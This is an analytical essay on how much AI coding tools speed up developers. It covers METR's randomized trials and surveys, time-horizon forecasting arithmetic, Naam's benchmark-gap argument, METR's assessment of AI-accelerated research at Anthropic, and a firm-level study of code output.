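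Denicola found some of the repetitive work more engaging with AI because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, but he doesn't think it was faster. His account shows how someone can enjoy using AI and still lose time to it, though we can't tell from it how much time he lost. He forecast an hour for a test-writing job that took 4 hours and 20 minutes with AI, but he also misjudged tasks without AI, in both directions, and warns against reading much into single cases. He was also writing after METR had published the result, when the wasted time was easier to notice.

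Distraction may also have contributed a little, since developers spent a somewhat larger share of their time idle when AI was allowed. A second participant, Ruby, recalls in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* often losing the time AI saved by looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it had finished. Ruby says this happened much less during the trial, and Denicola says the recordings kept him from getting distracted at all.

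### Would more practice have removed the slowdown?

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, thinks that learning to get a large benefit from them takes much longer than most people expect. He points to the developers' limited experience with Cursor. METR's training was also basic. In a 30-minute call, developers had to show that they could prompt the agent, accept its changes and undo them. Those skills are weak evidence that they knew when to use it.

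The trial offers only limited evidence that inexperience with Cursor caused the slowdown, since developers didn't clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours using it. An unfamiliar editor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, since developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer when AI was allowed.

Denicola had little experience with coding agents before the trial, which makes him the kind of person Willison has in mind, but he doubts that inexperience was a major cause of the slowdown. He found the agent easy to learn and thinks the size of the projects, the developers' expertise and the AI's unreliability mattered more. But he also says that he wrote no standing instructions for the agent and built no tools for it, because the effort wasn't worthwhile for nine tasks over a few weekends. He thinks it would be worthwhile if he could use agents in his day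 job. Such preparation could reduce the effort needed for every later attempt, and a short trial would mostly miss that benefit.

Even a trial of very experienced users would be hard to interpret. Becker and colleagues note that people who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. AI would then appear to speed them up even if they were no faster with it than before. Still, enough practice should eventually remove the slowdown, because people who learn exactly when not to use AI should be no slower for having it. For these developers, 30 to 50 hours of practice does not seem to have been enough.

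## Has the slowdown lasted, and what does the contrast imply for forecasts?

The slowdown probably hasn't lasted, although METR's attempt to measure the change had serious problems. METR began a second trial in August 2025, as developers were taking up coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). The trial covered more than 800 tasks and included ten of the original 16 developers, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. As before, developers described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

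| Group | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's result alone shows that AI saved time. Comparing the two trials is more informative. In the first trial, tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI allowed as without it. In the second, they took the returning developers 0.82 times as long. That is a 31% fall in the ratio, with a rough 95% interval of 5% to 50% if the two estimates are treated as independent. Something probably changed, though the comparison is inexact because the second figure leaves out six of the original developers.

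METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did told METR they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

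These choices probably hid some of AI's benefit. Developers in the first trial misjudged AI's overall effect, but they could tell which tasks suited it, so the tasks people withheld from the second trial are likely to be ones where AI helps a lot. As a hypothetical example, if those tasks would have made up a fifth of the new developers' work and AI halved the time they take, including them would move the estimate from −4% to −13%. METR also thinks its estimates probably understate the true speedup, but adds that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

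Unfinished work may have biased the results in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the slowest ones, work without AI would look faster than it was. Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Developers who ran agents often worked on something else while waiting, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI.

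METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models cause "material acceleration". The trial is better evidence that there is a speedup than of how large it is, and METR calls the data very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown.

### Other ways to measure the speedup

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had affected their work. It distinguished speed (how much faster they finish their tasks) from value (how much more their work is worth to them and their team). The two can differ because people take on extra work when AI makes it quick. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand, even though the project hardly needs one.

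Respondents reported a median speed gain of 3x. Three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4x and 2x. Respondents also estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3x in March 2025, during the first trial, which found a slowdown among a different group of people.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's staff, who knew developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

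METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving every participant the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

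Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so people who depend on it had no reason to stay away. But because the pilot only compares two models, it can't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. The goal was also unusually easy to measure, since anyone can time a script.

### How a gap becomes a delay

Some forecasts extend the time-horizon trend to estimate when AI will be able to do work that takes people months or years. If AI's usable work falls short of its benchmark results, the forecast dates are too early. The size of the error depends on whether the gap is constant.

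Suppose the benchmark horizon doubles every D months, and the horizon for usable work is always k times shorter. Usable work reaches today's benchmark horizon after it has doubled enough times to make up the factor k:

delay = D · log₂(k)

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for AI time horizons. The March 2025 study put it at about seven months, and a January refit with more tasks (METR, 2026) gave a similar 196 days for the whole period since 2019. The table shows the delay at the faster and slower rates.

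| Gap (k) | Delay if D = 3.6 months | Delay if D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 100 | 24 months | 47 months |
| 1,000 | 36 months | 70 months |

METR found an about sixfold gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it replaced test results with maintainers' decisions, though that estimate is very rough. Much larger gaps are plausible in other kinds of work, since METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. But the delay grows with the logarithm of the gap, so making the gap ten times larger adds only another year at the faster rate.

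Errors in the horizons themselves matter less for the same reason. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would shift a forecast by about four months at the faster rate, or eight at the slower one. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

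If the gap k is growing, the delay grows too. When k doubles every G months and the benchmark horizon doubles every D months, the horizon for usable work doubles every 1/(1/D − 1/G) months. For example, if the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the gap starts at ten and doubles every 7.2 months, the horizon for usable work doubles every 7.2 months. It then takes 24 months to reach today's benchmark horizon, rather than the 12 it would take with a constant gap. It takes 48 months to reach the level the benchmark horizon will reach in 12, a delay of 36 months. If the gap grew as fast as the benchmark horizon, the horizon for usable work would not grow at all.

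None of this shows when AI starts to save experts time, which also depends on whether it succeeds often enough to make up for the time spent prompting and checking it.

### Is usable work falling further behind?

Some evidence supports a constant gap. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, although the horizons were very different. The 50% and 80% horizons also follow similar trends. But this evidence mostly compares one set of benchmarks with another. METR's maintainer study directly compared test results with usable work. It suggested that usable work was improving more slowly, but the result was too uncertain to settle whether the gap is constant.

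The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap is large and growing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google about AI on work inside the companies. He compares their 80% horizons with estimates that convert models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. He also compares them with AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically. These are his ratios:

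| Horizon at 80% success | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate for the same model | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |
| Estimate for the best model on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |

The last row implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The first row is the best guide to k, because the others also include differences between models or errors in an old forecast. A constant 33-fold gap would delay usable work by about 18 months at the faster doubling time, or 35 months at the slower one. That delay would matter a great deal to anyone forecasting dramatic change next year, but it wouldn't refute the trend. Naam's stronger claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew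 much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. Four months is a short period for inferring a lasting divergence, since it covers barely more than one doubling at METR's current rate.

The 33-fold figure is also uncertain. The benchmark side is an estimate from ECI scores, not a METR measurement. In May 2026, METR warned that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the companies measured task length by the time their own staff would need, some of the gap would come from comparing experts with newcomers, who can take many times as long on the same task.

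Naam responds to several objections. One is that some real tasks may be impossible, which could matter a lot at 80% reliability. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an AI would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the fitted curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would cut the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to about 4. If more than 20% were impossible, no AI could reach 80%. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures.

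The internal horizons of 9 and 12 minutes fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. If the companies' work followed the same pattern, their horizons should be rising quickly. Slow growth at these lengths would therefore cast more doubt on the extrapolations than slow growth at several hours. It could also mean that human time is a poor measure of what makes this work difficult.

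METR's November update gives a reason why such work might lag. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgment may keep lagging because it is harder to train with automatic checks.

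Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tested six models on real tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None met its standard for employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores of any model. Results like these show that high benchmark scores still don't guarantee usable work in late 2026. They don't show whether the gap is growing, which would require testing a series of models against the same standard.

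### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Benchmark progress may be getting faster because AI is doing useful research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

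The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading.

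METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help its competitors.

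If METR's assessment is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

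Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, doubling the pace of discovery with the same compute takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. As researchers use up the easier ideas, they need still more labour to keep up the pace, so Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

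The agreement between those numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because people's reports of their own speed have been unreliable and the calculation magnifies any error in its starting point. If overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast, the same assumptions would require the labour of about 2 to 2.6 times as many researchers, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. Even the lower figure would be a large change from a 19% slowdown. But it would not show that AI helps as much elsewhere, since Anthropic's researchers have stronger unreleased models and much of their work has measurable results.

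### More code without much more output

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 ordinary software companies using data from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared changes at firms that adopted AI coding tools with changes at firms that adopted them later or not at all. The comparison measures the effect of AI if the firms would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

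After firms adopted coding agents, developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the firms did not resolve significantly more issues or finish significantly more projects, and Chen and Stratton's estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The issues didn't seem to be getting larger. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of code needed revision.

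Faster coding may have little effect on total output because coding is only part of the work. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a project's time. If developers write code 30% faster and everything else takes as long as before, the firm finishes about 10% more projects, which is within the study's limit. Longer reviews would reduce that gain. Even if writing code took no time, output would rise by only 67%, because the other 60% of the work would remain.

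This limit does not depend on the time horizon, so a forecast can be right about AI's coding ability and still overestimate its effect on a firm. The limit would rise if AI could also take over code review, but then it would have to judge whether code is good enough to merge.
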